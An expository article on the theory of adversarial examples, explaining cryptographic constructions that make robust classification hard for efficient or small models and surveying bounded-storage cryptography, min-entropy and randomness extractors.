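# Bounded-storage cryptography and the limits of small robust classifiers

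## What would it mean for a small model to resist adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) labels it wrongly. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice, which can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, credit the term to Szegedy and colleagues, and note that researchers on spam filtering had encountered the problem much earlier. The attacker acts after the classifier has been trained and put into use. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack, called poisoning, and is not discussed here.

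Few defences against adversarial examples come with proofs. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) divides defences into empirical ones, which need a reasonable amount of computing but guarantee nothing, and provable ones, which offer guarantees but often need too much computing to be practical. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise describes many mitigations as empirical and limited. Another approach is to ask what any successful defence must require. One possible requirement is a larger model. Theorists have constructed some classification tasks for which they can prove that no sufficiently small model resists attack. Some of these proofs borrow from the bounded-storage model, a setting in cryptography where secrets stay safe because an opponent cannot store enough data.

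### Metrics, budgets and robust classifiers

Whether a change counts as slight depends on the choice of a metric and a budget. The metric measures how far one input is from another, and the budget is the largest distance the attacker may move an input. For images, a common metric is the Euclidean distance between two lists of pixel values. For strings of bits, the usual choice is the Hamming metric, which counts the positions where two strings differ. The strings 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2.

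Without a budget the problem makes no sense. Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, point out that an attacker with no limit could simply replace an input of one class with a genuine input of another, and any good classifier would then change its label. A classifier is robust if, with high probability over the inputs it meets, its label stays correct after every change within the budget. Write d for the metric, r for the budget and C for the classifier. The robust error is then the probability, over a random input x, that

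some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r has C(x′) ≠ the label of x.

Setting r to 0 gives back the ordinary error rate.

A toy task shows how far a classifier's error rate under attack can exceed its error rate on unaltered inputs. Suppose every input of class 0 is the string 000000000 and every input of class 1 is 111111111. A classifier that reads only the first bit makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, but an attacker with a budget of 1 can defeat it every time by flipping that bit. A classifier that takes the majority of the nine bits is equally accurate on unaltered inputs and stays correct for any budget up to 4. At a budget of 5, no classifier can resist attack on both classes, because the attacker can turn either string into 111110000, and any label for that string is wrong for one of the classes.

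The definition above compares the classifier's output on an altered input with the label of the original input. One could instead compare it with the true label of the altered input. Gourdeau and colleagues show that the two definitions can give very different results. For example, the parity rule labels a string by whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. Flipping a single bit changes the true label, so a classifier that labels every string correctly has a robust error of 100% under the first definition and 0% under the second. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the second. Döttling and colleagues use the first, which suits tasks where a small change should not change what the input is.

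The choice of metric matters more than the toy task suggests. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes so many pixel values that the new image is far from the original in Euclidean distance, although a person would hardly notice the shift. Döttling and colleagues argue that no single metric captures exactly the changes that people fail to notice. A designer who trains a classifier to resist small changes under one metric may therefore have chosen the wrong metric.

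### The model as a message

Every argument about storage depends on dividing the work into two stages. In the first, a learner (the training algorithm) receives labelled examples and outputs a string of bits, the model. In the second, a classifier receives that string and a new, possibly altered input, and outputs a label. Here "model" means only the string of bits, although people often use the word for the whole trained system.

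The model is thus a message of limited length from the learner to the classifier. The designer fixes the classifier's program before any data arrive, so the program contains no facts about the particular task, and anything the classifier uses from the training data must be in the message. A learner may read a terabyte of examples, but if it writes a one-megabyte model, the classifier has only one megabyte of information about them. The learner must also choose what to keep before the attacker alters anything.

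*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) defines size by counting the different models a learner could produce. A learner outputs models of at most p bits if, over all the training data it could receive, it produces at most 2^p different models. With 10 bits, for example, it can produce at most 1,024. Garg and colleagues count "parameters" in bits, whereas engineers usually count a neural network's numerical weights, each of which takes several bits to store.

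Without a limit on the model's size, learning and classification need not be separate stages. Döttling and colleagues describe a trivial learner that copies all its training data into the model, so the classifier can train afresh whenever an input arrives. If the classifier is also given the attacker's metric at that point, it can train for exactly that metric. Such a system may well be robust, but its model doesn't condense the training data, so the question is interesting only when the model must be much shorter than the data.

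An attacker does not need to see the model itself. Many attacks require only query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the labels the model returns, which any customer of an online service has. NIST regards these attacks as the most practical.

### Data, computing time and storage

Robustness might require more training data, more computing time, or more storage for the model. A task can require a lot of one and little of the others. Estimating the bias of a coin to three decimal places takes around a million tosses, but the answer fits in ten bits. Finding the prime factors of a very large number requires no data beyond the number itself and has a short answer, but nobody knows a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer. A table of a million coin-flip labels can be copied in one pass, but it will not fit in much less than a million bits.

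Early theory concentrated on data and computing time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists; finding one takes too much data; finding one takes too much computation; or researchers had not yet found the right algorithm. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, used a longer list that added a fifth possibility, that robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to run, but neither list includes storage.

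*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest result on how much data robustness requires. It considers two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, one for each class, each following a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. With a suitable amount of overlap, a single labelled example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by a small constant amount, the number of examples needed rises to about √d, up to a logarithmic factor. In 10,000 dimensions, that means on the order of 100 examples instead of one. No learning algorithm can avoid this increase. The increase does depend on the data, however. In a second task, where each coordinate is either +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds every coordinate back to the nearer of the two values needs no more data for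 robustness than for ordinary accuracy.

Bubeck and colleagues found that robustness usually requires only a modest amount of extra data. If a finite family of candidate classifiers contains a robust one, a learner can find a nearly as robust one from a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the family's size. For a family of 2^1000 candidates, that number is proportional to 1,000. By contrast, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that for some very simple rules on bit strings, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 2^ρ, where ρ is the attacker's budget. The two findings conflict less than they appear to because they rely on different labels. The second line of work, which began with Gourdeau and colleagues, judges the classifier by the true labels of altered inputs, which the training data do not contain, while Bubeck and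 colleagues need only the labels of the original inputs.

The method of Bubeck and colleagues requires the learner to compare all the candidates, which is infeasible when there are 2^1000 of them. A learner can therefore have enough data but not enough computing time. Cryptography provides tasks for which very probably no faster search exists.

Limited storage can prevent a learner from fitting what the classifier will need into the model, even if the learner has ample data and time and knows everything about the task.

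### Some cryptographic vocabulary

Cryptographers set the difficulty of breaking a scheme with a security parameter, λ, which can be thought of as the length of a key in bits. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ, such as λ² or λ⁵. Trying every key takes 2^λ steps, which grows faster than any polynomial and is about 3 × 10³⁸ when λ is 128. Degwekar and colleagues caution that polynomial time is only a rough approximation of what is feasible in practice, but the theorems use it throughout.

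A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle a major open problem in computer science by showing that P and NP differ.

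A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. The output is still far from truly random, because a 100-bit seed can produce at most 2^100 different strings, however long they are.

A digital signature is a tag that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message. Anyone can check the tag with the matching public key, but no efficient forger can produce a valid tag for a different message. Any one-way function is enough to build both signatures and pseudorandom generators.

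Public-key encryption also uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1 noticeably better than by guessing. Telling the two apart is a two-class classification task, so encryption is a convenient source of hard classification tasks.

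Error-correcting codes, by contrast, add redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after a limited number of changes. They do not hide the message or depend on any unproved assumption. The nine-fold repetition in the toy task above is the simplest kind of code and corrects up to four flipped bits. In the constructed tasks, codes protect chosen parts of an input from the attacker.

Finally, a proof by reduction connects these tools to classifiers. The proof gives an explicit procedure that would turn any robust classifier for the task into an efficient method of breaking, for example, the encryption scheme. If the scheme is secure, no such classifier exists, so the conclusion is only as certain as the scheme's security.

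### What a separation proves

A separation is a theorem showing that two kinds of learner, attacker or model differ on at least one task. For example, Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning takes more data than ordinary learning on a task involving Gaussian clouds. Because one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about every task, a separation can refute the claim that a good enough training method will always compress a robust classifier into a small model. It does not show how many other tasks, or which ones, behave the same way.

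Theorists in this area are mostly cautious about applying their results to real-world tasks. Garg and colleagues write that their result does not extend to all learning problems, and call it an open question whether anything similar happens in real-world ones. Degwekar and colleagues, who study tasks that are hard because of limits on computing time, say they would be very surprised if cryptography turned up in natural tasks such as image classification. Schmidt and colleagues think their own lower bound applies more widely, because any richer task that can simulate their simple one is at least as hard. That argument is stronger for a task built from Gaussian data than for one built from encrypted labels, because few natural datasets are likely to simulate the encrypted task.

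The central claim about storage consists of two separations, both conditional on cryptographic assumptions. Döttling and colleagues prove that a small model can solve a certain task robustly if the learner knows the attacker's metric. If the attacker can instead choose the metric after training, they prove that every efficient classifier fails at this task unless its model is far larger. Garg and colleagues prove that even when the metric is fixed and known, there is a task on which an efficient learner needs a larger model for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. A learner with unlimited computing time could achieve both on that task with a very small model.

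## How did cryptography first show that robust learning can be hard?

Theorists studying adversarial examples first considered limits on computing time in 2018, two years before they considered limits on storage. That May, Bubeck and colleagues described a task in which a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier, but a broad class of algorithms would need an infeasible amount of computation to find one. Over the following year, theorists used a cryptographic assumption to extend the result to all efficient algorithms, with a much simpler construction.

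### The appended label

Degwekar and colleagues start with a classification task that no efficient learner can solve, which they build from pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function F_k uses a secret key k to turn an input string x into a single bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from coin flips. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. An input of class 0 is a random string x followed by the bit F_k(x), and an input of class 1 is a random x followed by the opposite bit. The training examples reveal F_k(x) for the strings they contain, but a new input almost always contains a new string, whose correct bit still looks like a coin flip, so no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing.

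Two changes make this a task about robustness. The designer passes each input through an error-correcting code and then adds the label itself as one extra bit outside the code:

class 0: (0, Encode(x, F_k(x)))

class 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x)))

Ordinary learning is now trivial, because a classifier can read the first bit and ignore the rest. But an attacker with a budget of 1 can set that bit to 0 in every input, which leaves the classifier with the original, unlearnable task. A fast robust classifier still exists. It ignores the first bit, decodes the rest, and uses the key to check whether F_k(x) matches the decoded bit. With the code that Degwekar and colleagues use, it stays correct after any change to an eighth of the bits.

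A learner with unlimited computing time could find the key by trying every possible key and keeping the one that fits the training data. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so a few more than 128 examples would be enough for a 128-bit key. But the search would take up to 2^128 steps.

Gourdeau and colleagues give a version that needs only simple repetition. They start with any family of rules on n-bit strings that is hard to learn, repeat each bit 2k + 1 times, where k is the number of bits an adversary may flip, and append the label. With 100-bit strings and k = 4, each bit appears nine times and the input has 901 bits. A majority vote over each bit's nine copies recovers the original string after any four flips.

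The proof is a short reduction. Suppose an efficient learner could solve the long task robustly. Someone could then learn the original rule by lengthening each training example in the same way, appending its label, and running the robust learner. To label a new string, they would lengthen it, append a random bit in place of the label, and run the classifier. A robust classifier must answer correctly even when the last bit is wrong, so this procedure would solve the original task, which no efficient learner can do. The argument holds under either definition of robust error because no change within the budget alters the true label in this task.

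The attacker in these tasks needs no access to the classifier and very little computing power. In some later constructions, by contrast, limits on the attacker's computing time help the defender.

### From statistical queries to all efficient algorithms

The original result of Bubeck and colleagues concerned statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm can query the average, over the whole data distribution, of any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on an input and its label. It receives each answer with a small error and has no access to individual examples. Many standard training methods work this way, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent. The restriction lets theorists prove lower bounds without unproved assumptions.

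In Bubeck and colleagues' task, the inputs are points in d dimensions that follow a Gaussian distribution except within a hidden, randomly chosen subspace. The two classes are well separated in that subspace, but both match the Gaussian's means, variances and higher moments so closely that averages reveal almost nothing about the subspace's location. An extra coordinate reveals the label, so ordinary learning is easy. They proved that a statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn robustly, even if the error in each answer is exponentially small.

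The result had two weaknesses. The robust classifier tolerates changes only up to a size of about (log d)^0.49, whereas a typical input has length about √d. In 10,000 dimensions, these are roughly 3 and 100, ignoring constants. The result also applies only to methods that learn through statistical queries, which excludes methods such as labelling an input by its nearest training example. Bubeck and colleagues believed that their task was hard for every efficient algorithm but could not prove it.

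*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, November 2018) used cryptography to remove both weaknesses. In its warm-up example, class 0 consists of random n-bit strings and class 1 of the outputs of a pseudorandom generator with a seed of n/2 bits. By the definition of such a generator, no efficient classifier can separate the classes. A classifier with unlimited time can separate them robustly by searching for the nearest output. The generator has at most 2^(n/2) outputs among 2^n strings, so for large n a random string almost certainly differs from every output in more than a tenth of its positions. The search therefore still works after a constant fraction of the bits are changed. Flipping b bits moves a string a Euclidean distance of √b, so the classifier tolerates perturbations of order √n, the largest order possible for any robust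 classifier on these data.

The warm-up task has no efficient robust classifier, so it shows little about learning. To make learning the obstacle, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues needed a secret that makes classification easy for whoever holds it. They used the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which starts from a square modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes, repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, and outputs whether each root is odd or even. Anyone who knows the two primes can tell the outputs from random bits, but this is hard for everyone else under the quadratic residuosity assumption (roughly, that no efficient algorithm can decide which numbers are squares modulo N without knowing N's factors). Adding a coordinate for the label lets efficient learners reach high ordinary accuracy, but every efficient learner's robust accuracy stays close to chance.

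Degwekar and colleagues found a gap in this result. The two primes help a classifier recognise an intact output, but not one in which the attacker has flipped some bits. The classifier can try undoing every possible set of flips, but a 1,000-bit string has about 500,000 possible sets of two flips and more than 10^23 sets of ten. The known efficient classifier therefore tolerates only a constant number of flipped bits. A classifier that tolerates changes of order √n exists, but nobody knows whether an efficient one does, and the question is related to open problems in computational number theory. Adding an error-correcting code fixes the construction. The version with pseudorandom functions also relies on the existence of one-way functions, which is a weaker assumption than quadratic residuosity.

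### Tasks with no efficient robust classifier

Degwekar and colleagues also replace F_k in the same construction with a function g that no efficient algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing. No efficient classifier can solve the resulting task robustly, even one designed with full knowledge of the task. A randomly chosen g almost always has this property, so the result needs no unproved assumption. A classifier with unlimited time could still decode x, compute g(x) and answer correctly.

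One drawback is that whoever generates the data must also compute g. Degwekar and colleagues avoid this with a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings onto themselves, and a bit b(x) that is hard to predict from f(x). The generator picks x and can easily compute both f(x) and b(x), but the classifier sees f(x) and would have to work backwards to find b(x). This version, however, needs a cryptographic assumption.

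Degwekar and colleagues also built a task without an appended label, a feature that may seem contrived because few real datasets contain the answer in one fragile bit. The task uses a random linear code, which is a set of bit strings (codewords) defined by linear equations. Class 0 consists of codewords, and class 1 consists of codewords with every bit flipped. An ordinary learner can separate the classes with linear algebra. But when an attacker flips a few bits at random, the task becomes learning parity with noise, a well-studied problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

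The difficulty depends on how many bits the attacker can flip. For strings of 10,000 bits, ignoring constants that a proof would need, no efficient classifier is robust to an attacker who flips about 1,000 bits. If the attacker flips only about 10, a classifier with secret information about the code can correct the changes, but no efficient learner can find that information. An efficient learner can still learn the unaltered data well enough to generate new examples of both classes, so poor learning of that data doesn't explain its failure under attack.

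### Are such tasks likely in practice?

Degwekar and colleagues approached this question by reversing the construction. Suppose a task has a robust classifier, but one efficient attack leaves every efficient learner close to guessing. The attacked inputs from class 0 must differ from those from class 1, because the robust classifier can tell them apart, yet no efficient learner can. Cryptographers have long known how to build a one-way function from any two collections of inputs like these, if they can sample from both efficiently.

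Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result because either an efficient learner can find a robust classifier or the task provides a new cryptographic tool. Under further conditions, the task also gives a weak form of public-key encryption. The sender encrypts a bit by drawing an input from the class that matches it and adversarially perturbing that input, and the receiver decrypts it by running the robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues doubt that classifying photographs provides such tools, so they suggest that if a robust classifier exists for a natural task, there is probably also an efficient way to learn it that has not yet been found.

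That optimism depends on a strict definition of hardness, in which a single attack must work against every efficient learner. A task can also be hard in a weaker sense, in which attackers tailor their changes to each classifier. Degwekar and colleagues know of no way to obtain one-way functions from tasks that are hard only in this weaker sense, so robust image classification could be computationally hard without any cryptography hidden in the images.

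### Why data need not be the obstacle

Learning theorists usually measure the need for data in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a classifier with error at most ε, whatever distribution the data follow. The number of examples depends on the VC dimension of the family of candidate rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If the family has VC dimension v and contains a perfect rule, ordinary learning takes about

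(v + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, up to a constant factor.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that the same number of examples is enough for robust learning when the family contains a perfectly robust rule. This holds for any set of changes the attacker may make, as long as the learner knows the set in advance. They also matched the ordinary rate for families without a perfectly robust rule. Slightly earlier, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, had independently proved the result for families with a perfectly robust rule, using a different proof. The best previous bound grew exponentially with v.

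Both methods train many classifiers on random selections of the data and take a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each example with probability 1/2 and choose a rule that is robust on the examples kept. To bound the error of the vote, they leave out one example at a time and count how many of these an attacker could make the vote misclassify. A rule cannot fail on an example it was trained on, so a rule that fails on r particular examples must come from a selection that omitted all r, and only a fraction 2^−r of selections do. A family with a small VC dimension can produce only a limited number of different error patterns. These two facts would contradict each other if the vote failed on too many left-out examples, so it fails on at most 60v of them, however large the dataset is.

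A task that can be learned from few examples may still require a lot of computation. Montasser showed that for some families, any learner that relies on a black-box procedure for robust training must run it at least 2^(v+1) − 1 times, even with unlimited data. For v = 20, that is about two million runs. The procedure itself may also be infeasible. In the task with pseudorandom functions, choosing a rule that is robust on the training data means finding a key that fits the data, which no efficient learner can do.

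### Results that do require more data

Several theorems seem to contradict Hanneke and Shaeiri's result, which compares worst cases over all distributions. They point to the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, where robustness raised the number of examples needed from one to about √d in d dimensions. For linear rules in 10,000 dimensions, the worst case takes on the order of 10,000 examples with or without an attacker. The Gaussian task takes far fewer, even with robustness.

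Gourdeau and colleagues, who judge a classifier by the true labels of altered inputs, give an example using rules that output 1 only if every bit in a chosen set is 1. Suppose two such rules depend on separate sets of 40 bits. On random strings both almost always output 0, and a learner would need about 2^40 examples, roughly a trillion, to expect to see a 1 from either. But an attacker who can change up to 20 bits can often fill in the missing 1s for one rule, so that the two rules disagree. The learner must predict the correct label for these altered inputs, even though its data almost never contain such inputs. This difficulty doesn't arise under Hanneke and Shaeiri's definition, which uses the original input's label.

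Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, use the label of the original input and still find that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions d. Their task resembles the appended-label construction. The first d − 1 coordinates are randomly +1 or −1, and the label can be any function of them. The last coordinate has the same sign as the label but is so small that the attacker can reduce it to 0. With 50,000 examples in 23 dimensions, every learner has an average robust accuracy below 51%, however much computing time it has.

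Robust learning needs many examples here because the family is so large. The set of all functions of 22 binary coordinates has VC dimension 2^22, or about 4.2 million, so Hanneke and Shaeiri's formula also gives a requirement of millions of examples. Ordinary learning of the same family would need as many in the worst case. Ordinary learning is easy in Prach and Lampert's task only because the last coordinate reveals the label.

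### What remains open about model size

The hardness results based on computing time apply to models of any size that an efficient learner can write. In the task with pseudorandom functions, a robust classifier needs to store only the key, which might take 128 bits, but extra storage does not help the learner find it. Even if the learner copied all its training data into the model, the classifier would still have to guess on new strings. The proof for the function g covers classifiers given any polynomial amount of stored information.

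Prach and Lampert's task requires a large model, because a robust classifier must store the labels of millions of unrelated strings. But it also requires a comparable number of examples, so a learner would run short of data as well as storage. To show that model size alone can be the obstacle, theorists needed a task that an efficient learner can solve robustly with a large model but not with a small one.

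## How can limited storage keep a secret safe?

Most modern encryption is secure only because an opponent lacks the time to break it. In the bounded-storage model, the opponent has unlimited time but cannot store enough of the data that the secret depends on. In the original setting, a sender wants to get a message to a receiver while the opponent listens. In the theorems about small classifiers, the classifier is in the opponent's position, because it has only its stored model to work from.

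The simplest perfectly secure cipher is the one-time pad. The sender and receiver share a random string of bits, called the pad, that is as long as the message. The sender adds the pad to the message bit by bit modulo 2, so each bit of the result is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. Adding the pad again recovers the message. Someone who sees the result without the pad learns nothing about the message except its length. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that perfect secrecy always requires a key at least as long as the message, so two people who want to exchange a gigabyte must first share a gigabyte of key in secret.

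### A string too long to store

Shannon's theorem assumes that the opponent has seen everything except the key. In *A Provably-Secure Strongly-Randomized Cipher* (1990), Maurer showed that a short key can protect a long message if that assumption fails. A public source, such as a satellite, broadcasts so many random bits that nobody can store them all. The sender and receiver use a short shared key to select positions in the broadcast, and they combine the bits at those positions into a pad. The opponent hears the same broadcast but doesn't know which positions matter, and has to discard much of it.

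Combining broadcast bits helps protect the pad even when the opponent has stored many of them. Suppose the opponent has stored half of the broadcast. If each bit of the pad were a single broadcast bit, the opponent would know about half of the pad. If each bit of the pad is instead the sum modulo 2 of 20 broadcast bits, the opponent needs all 20 to compute it, and has them all only about one time in a million. If even one is missing, the sum is equally likely to be 0 or 1 as far as the opponent can tell.

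The key has to stay secret only until the broadcast is over. Vadhan (2003), in *On Constructing Locally Computable Extractors and Cryptosystems in the Bounded Storage Model*, defines security so that even an opponent who is given the key and unlimited memory after the broadcast cannot distinguish the pad from random bits. Aumann, Ding and Rabin had named this property everlasting security. Ordinary encryption lacks it, because an opponent can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it in twenty years with a faster computer or a better algorithm. An opponent in the bounded-storage model cannot do this, because the broadcast bits it failed to store are gone.

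The proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about hard problems, because it places no limit on the opponent's computing time. It does assume that the broadcast is sufficiently random and that the opponent's storage stays within the stated limit. The safety margin is also smaller than in ordinary encryption. Cachin and Maurer point out in *Unconditional Security Against Memory-Bounded Adversaries* that the storage an opponent needs grows only in proportion to the amount of data broadcast. If the opponent doubles their storage, the sender must broadcast about twice as much, whereas adding one bit to an ordinary key doubles the work of trying every key.

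### Measuring what the opponent cannot predict

The opponent need not store individual bits of the broadcast. They could store sums of many bits, or a compressed version of the whole string. A proof therefore cannot just count missing positions, and needs a measure of how unpredictable the whole string remains. The usual measure is min-entropy. If p is the probability of the likeliest value of a random string X, then

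H∞(X) = log₂(1/p).

If a string has k bits of min-entropy, the best possible guess is correct with probability 2^−k. A uniformly random 1,000-bit string has 1,000 bits of min-entropy.

Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure, captures average unpredictability, which can be misleading here. Suppose a 1,000-bit string is all zeros half of the time and uniformly random otherwise. Its Shannon entropy is about 501 bits, but its min-entropy is only about 1 bit, because the guess "all zeros" is right half of the time. A cipher that relied on this string would also fail half of the time.

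A random string stays unpredictable to an opponent who has stored much less information about it than the string contains. Suppose an opponent who has stored m bits about a uniformly random n-bit string can reconstruct the string with probability p. Someone who had stored nothing could guess those m bits at random, follow the same procedure, and succeed with probability at least p × 2^−m. But nobody can guess n random bits with probability above 2^−n, so p is at most 2^−(n−m).

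This bound is an average over everything the opponent might have stored, so in an unlucky case the opponent could know more. Cachin and Maurer therefore use a lemma about the particular value stored. For any r greater than 0, the string keeps at least n − m − r bits of min-entropy, except with probability at most 2^−r. In the proof, a stored value is rare if its probability is below 2^−(m+r). There are at most 2^m possible values, so the chance of storing a rare one is below 2^−r. Learning that an event of probability q has happened can multiply the probability of any string by at most 1/q. Learning a stored value that is not rare therefore multiplies any string's probability by at most 2^(m+r), which removes at most m + r bits of min-entropy.

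For example, if an opponent stores 600 bits about a random 1,000-bit string, at least 360 bits of min-entropy remain, except with probability 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. This holds however the opponent computes the 600 bits.

### From an unpredictable string to a random-looking bit

A string can be unpredictable as a whole even if the opponent knows many of its bits. An opponent who has stored the first half of a string cannot guess the whole string, but would already know any pad taken from that half. The sender and receiver therefore need a randomness extractor, a function that turns a partly unpredictable string into nearly uniform bits.

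An extractor takes two inputs, the string and a short random seed. It is a strong (k, ε)-extractor if, whenever the string has at least k bits of min-entropy, no test can distinguish the seed and output together from uniformly random bits with an advantage greater than ε, even with unlimited time.

The seed is necessary. Any fixed rule that turns n-bit strings into a single bit gives the same output for at least half of them. A string drawn at random from those strings has at least n − 1 bits of min-entropy, yet the rule's output is always the same.

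*Encryption against Storage-Bounded Adversaries from On-Line Strong Extractors* (Lu, 2004) connected extractors with the bounded-storage model. The shared key is the extractor's seed, and the broadcast is its input string. By the lemma above, enough min-entropy remains in the broadcast after the opponent has stored what they can, and the extractor turns it into a pad. Because a strong extractor's output looks random even to someone who knows the seed, the opponent gains nothing by learning the key later.

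The inner product modulo 2 is a simple extractor with a one-bit output. Given a string P and a seed x of the same length, it adds up the bits of P at the positions where x has a 1, and outputs 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. For example, if P is 10110010 and x is 01100101, x selects the second, third, sixth and eighth bits of P, which are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their total is 1, so the output is 1.

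Suppose P consists of 8 random bits and the opponent has stored the first 4. The opponent then learns x and has to predict the output. If x has a 0 at all four unseen positions, which happens with probability 1/16, the opponent can calculate the answer. Otherwise the output depends on at least one unseen bit, and any prediction is right half of the time. The overall chance of success is

1/16 + (15/16 × 1/2) = 17/32,

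or about 53%. With u unseen bits, it is 1/2 + 2^−(u+1). With 40 unseen bits, the opponent's advantage over a coin flip is less than one in a trillion.

The opponent can sometimes do better by storing a combination of bits than by storing individual bits. Suppose P has two bits and the opponent can store one. An opponent who stores the first bit predicts the inner product correctly 75% of the time. An opponent who stores whether both bits are 1 does better. If both are 1, the opponent knows P completely. If not, three values of P remain, and the opponent is right 75% of the time on average over x. Since both bits are 1 in a quarter of cases, the overall success rate is 13/16, or about 81%.

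The leftover hash lemma limits how much such tricks can gain. If P has n random bits and the opponent stores any m bits of information about it, the opponent's chance of success is at most 1/2 + 2^−((n−m)/2 + 1). For the 8-bit example, the bound is 62.5%. If P is 80 bits longer than the stored information, the advantage is again below one in a trillion.

### Reading only a few positions

The inner product is impractical for a long broadcast because the seed must be as long as the broadcast, and the sender and receiver must use about half of the bits. Vadhan's sample-then-extract method avoids both problems by dividing the seed into two parts. The first part selects a few positions in the broadcast, and the second is the seed for an ordinary extractor, which the sender and receiver apply only to the bits at those positions.

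The method works because a random sample of the string keeps roughly its share of the min-entropy, as Nisan and Zuckerman first proved in 1996. If the string is read one bit at a time, each bit adds some unpredictability, given the bits before it. If the string's min-entropy is 40% of its length, these contributions average at least 0.4 per position. As in an opinion poll, the average over a random sample is very probably close to the average over the whole string, so 1,000 sampled bits have nearly 400 bits of min-entropy. A very surprising bit can contribute far more than its share, much as one billionaire can distort a survey of incomes, so Vadhan caps the contribution of each bit and shows that the cap loses little.

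Choosing every position independently would require a long key. In a broadcast of 10^15 bits, each position takes 50 bits to specify, so 1,000 positions would need a 50,000-bit key. Other sampling methods need a much shorter key because they choose positions that are not fully independent but still represent the whole broadcast well. With the best of these methods, the key's length grows only with the logarithms of the broadcast's length and of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The number of positions read is proportional to the length of the pad plus log(1/ε). Vadhan proved that no method can reduce the key length or the number of positions read by more than a constant factor.

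The sender and receiver can also reuse the key with a new broadcast each time. The error grows only in proportion to the number of uses.

### How the storage results improved

Maurer's original proof covered only opponents who store individual bits of the string. He justified this restriction by imagining a permanent string too long to read in full, such as the surface of the Moon. In 1997, Cachin and Maurer gave the first proof that covered opponents who store any kind of information about the string, but their scheme had a significant chance of failure, about 1 in 10,000 in their main example. The storage that the sender and receiver need grows with the inverse square of that chance, so making failure ten times less likely takes about a hundred times as much storage.

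Aumann, Ding and Rabin removed this weakness for a one-bit pad, but for a longer pad they needed either a much longer broadcast or a shared key longer than the pad. *Optimal Randomizer Efficiency in the Bounded-Storage Model* (Dziembowski and Maurer, 2004) proved that neither is necessary. In its scheme, a short key gives a long pad even if the opponent can store nearly as many bits as the broadcast contains, which is the theoretical limit. At the sizes Dziembowski and Maurer considered closest to practical use, the proof covers an opponent who can store about 10% of the broadcast.

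The two papers' examples give an idea of the quantities involved:

| | Cachin and Maurer | Dziembowski and Maurer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of broadcast | 1.5 × 10^15 bits | 1.25 × 10^16 bits |
| Opponent's storage | 8.8 × 10^14 bits | 10^15 bits |
| Shared key | 102 bits | 6,000 bits |
| Bits read by each party | 1.7 × 10^9 | 1.25 × 10^12 |
| Length of pad | 5 × 10^7 bits | 10^10 bits |

The first broadcast takes a day over a satellite channel that carries 16 gigabits per second, and the second takes about a day and a half at 100 gigabits per second. Cachin and Maurer called storage on this scale a major investment. But 10^15 bits is 125 terabytes, which now fits on a few hard drives, so a sender today would need a far longer broadcast. Messages sent under the old limit would still be safe from anyone who had only that much storage at the time.

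### Starting without a shared key

Cachin and Maurer also showed how two people who share no secret can create one. Each records the bits at random positions in the broadcast. Afterward, they publicly announce their positions and extract a key from the bits they both recorded. If each records q of the n bits, they can expect to have q²/n in common. In Cachin and Maurer's example, each stores 39 gigabytes from a broadcast of 8.6 × 10^15 bits. The overlap is about 13 million bits and gives a 61-kilobyte key, which is safe from an opponent with half a petabyte of storage except with probability about 1 in 1,000.

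This method works only if the opponent's storage, in bits, is at most roughly the square of each honest party's. Dziembowski and Maurer later proved a matching limit. In *Speak Much, Remember Little*, Dodis, Quach and Wichs (2023) noticed that the proof assumes only one broadcast too long for the opponent to store. By using many long broadcasts, they built a scheme that is secure against opponents with exponentially more storage than the honest parties.

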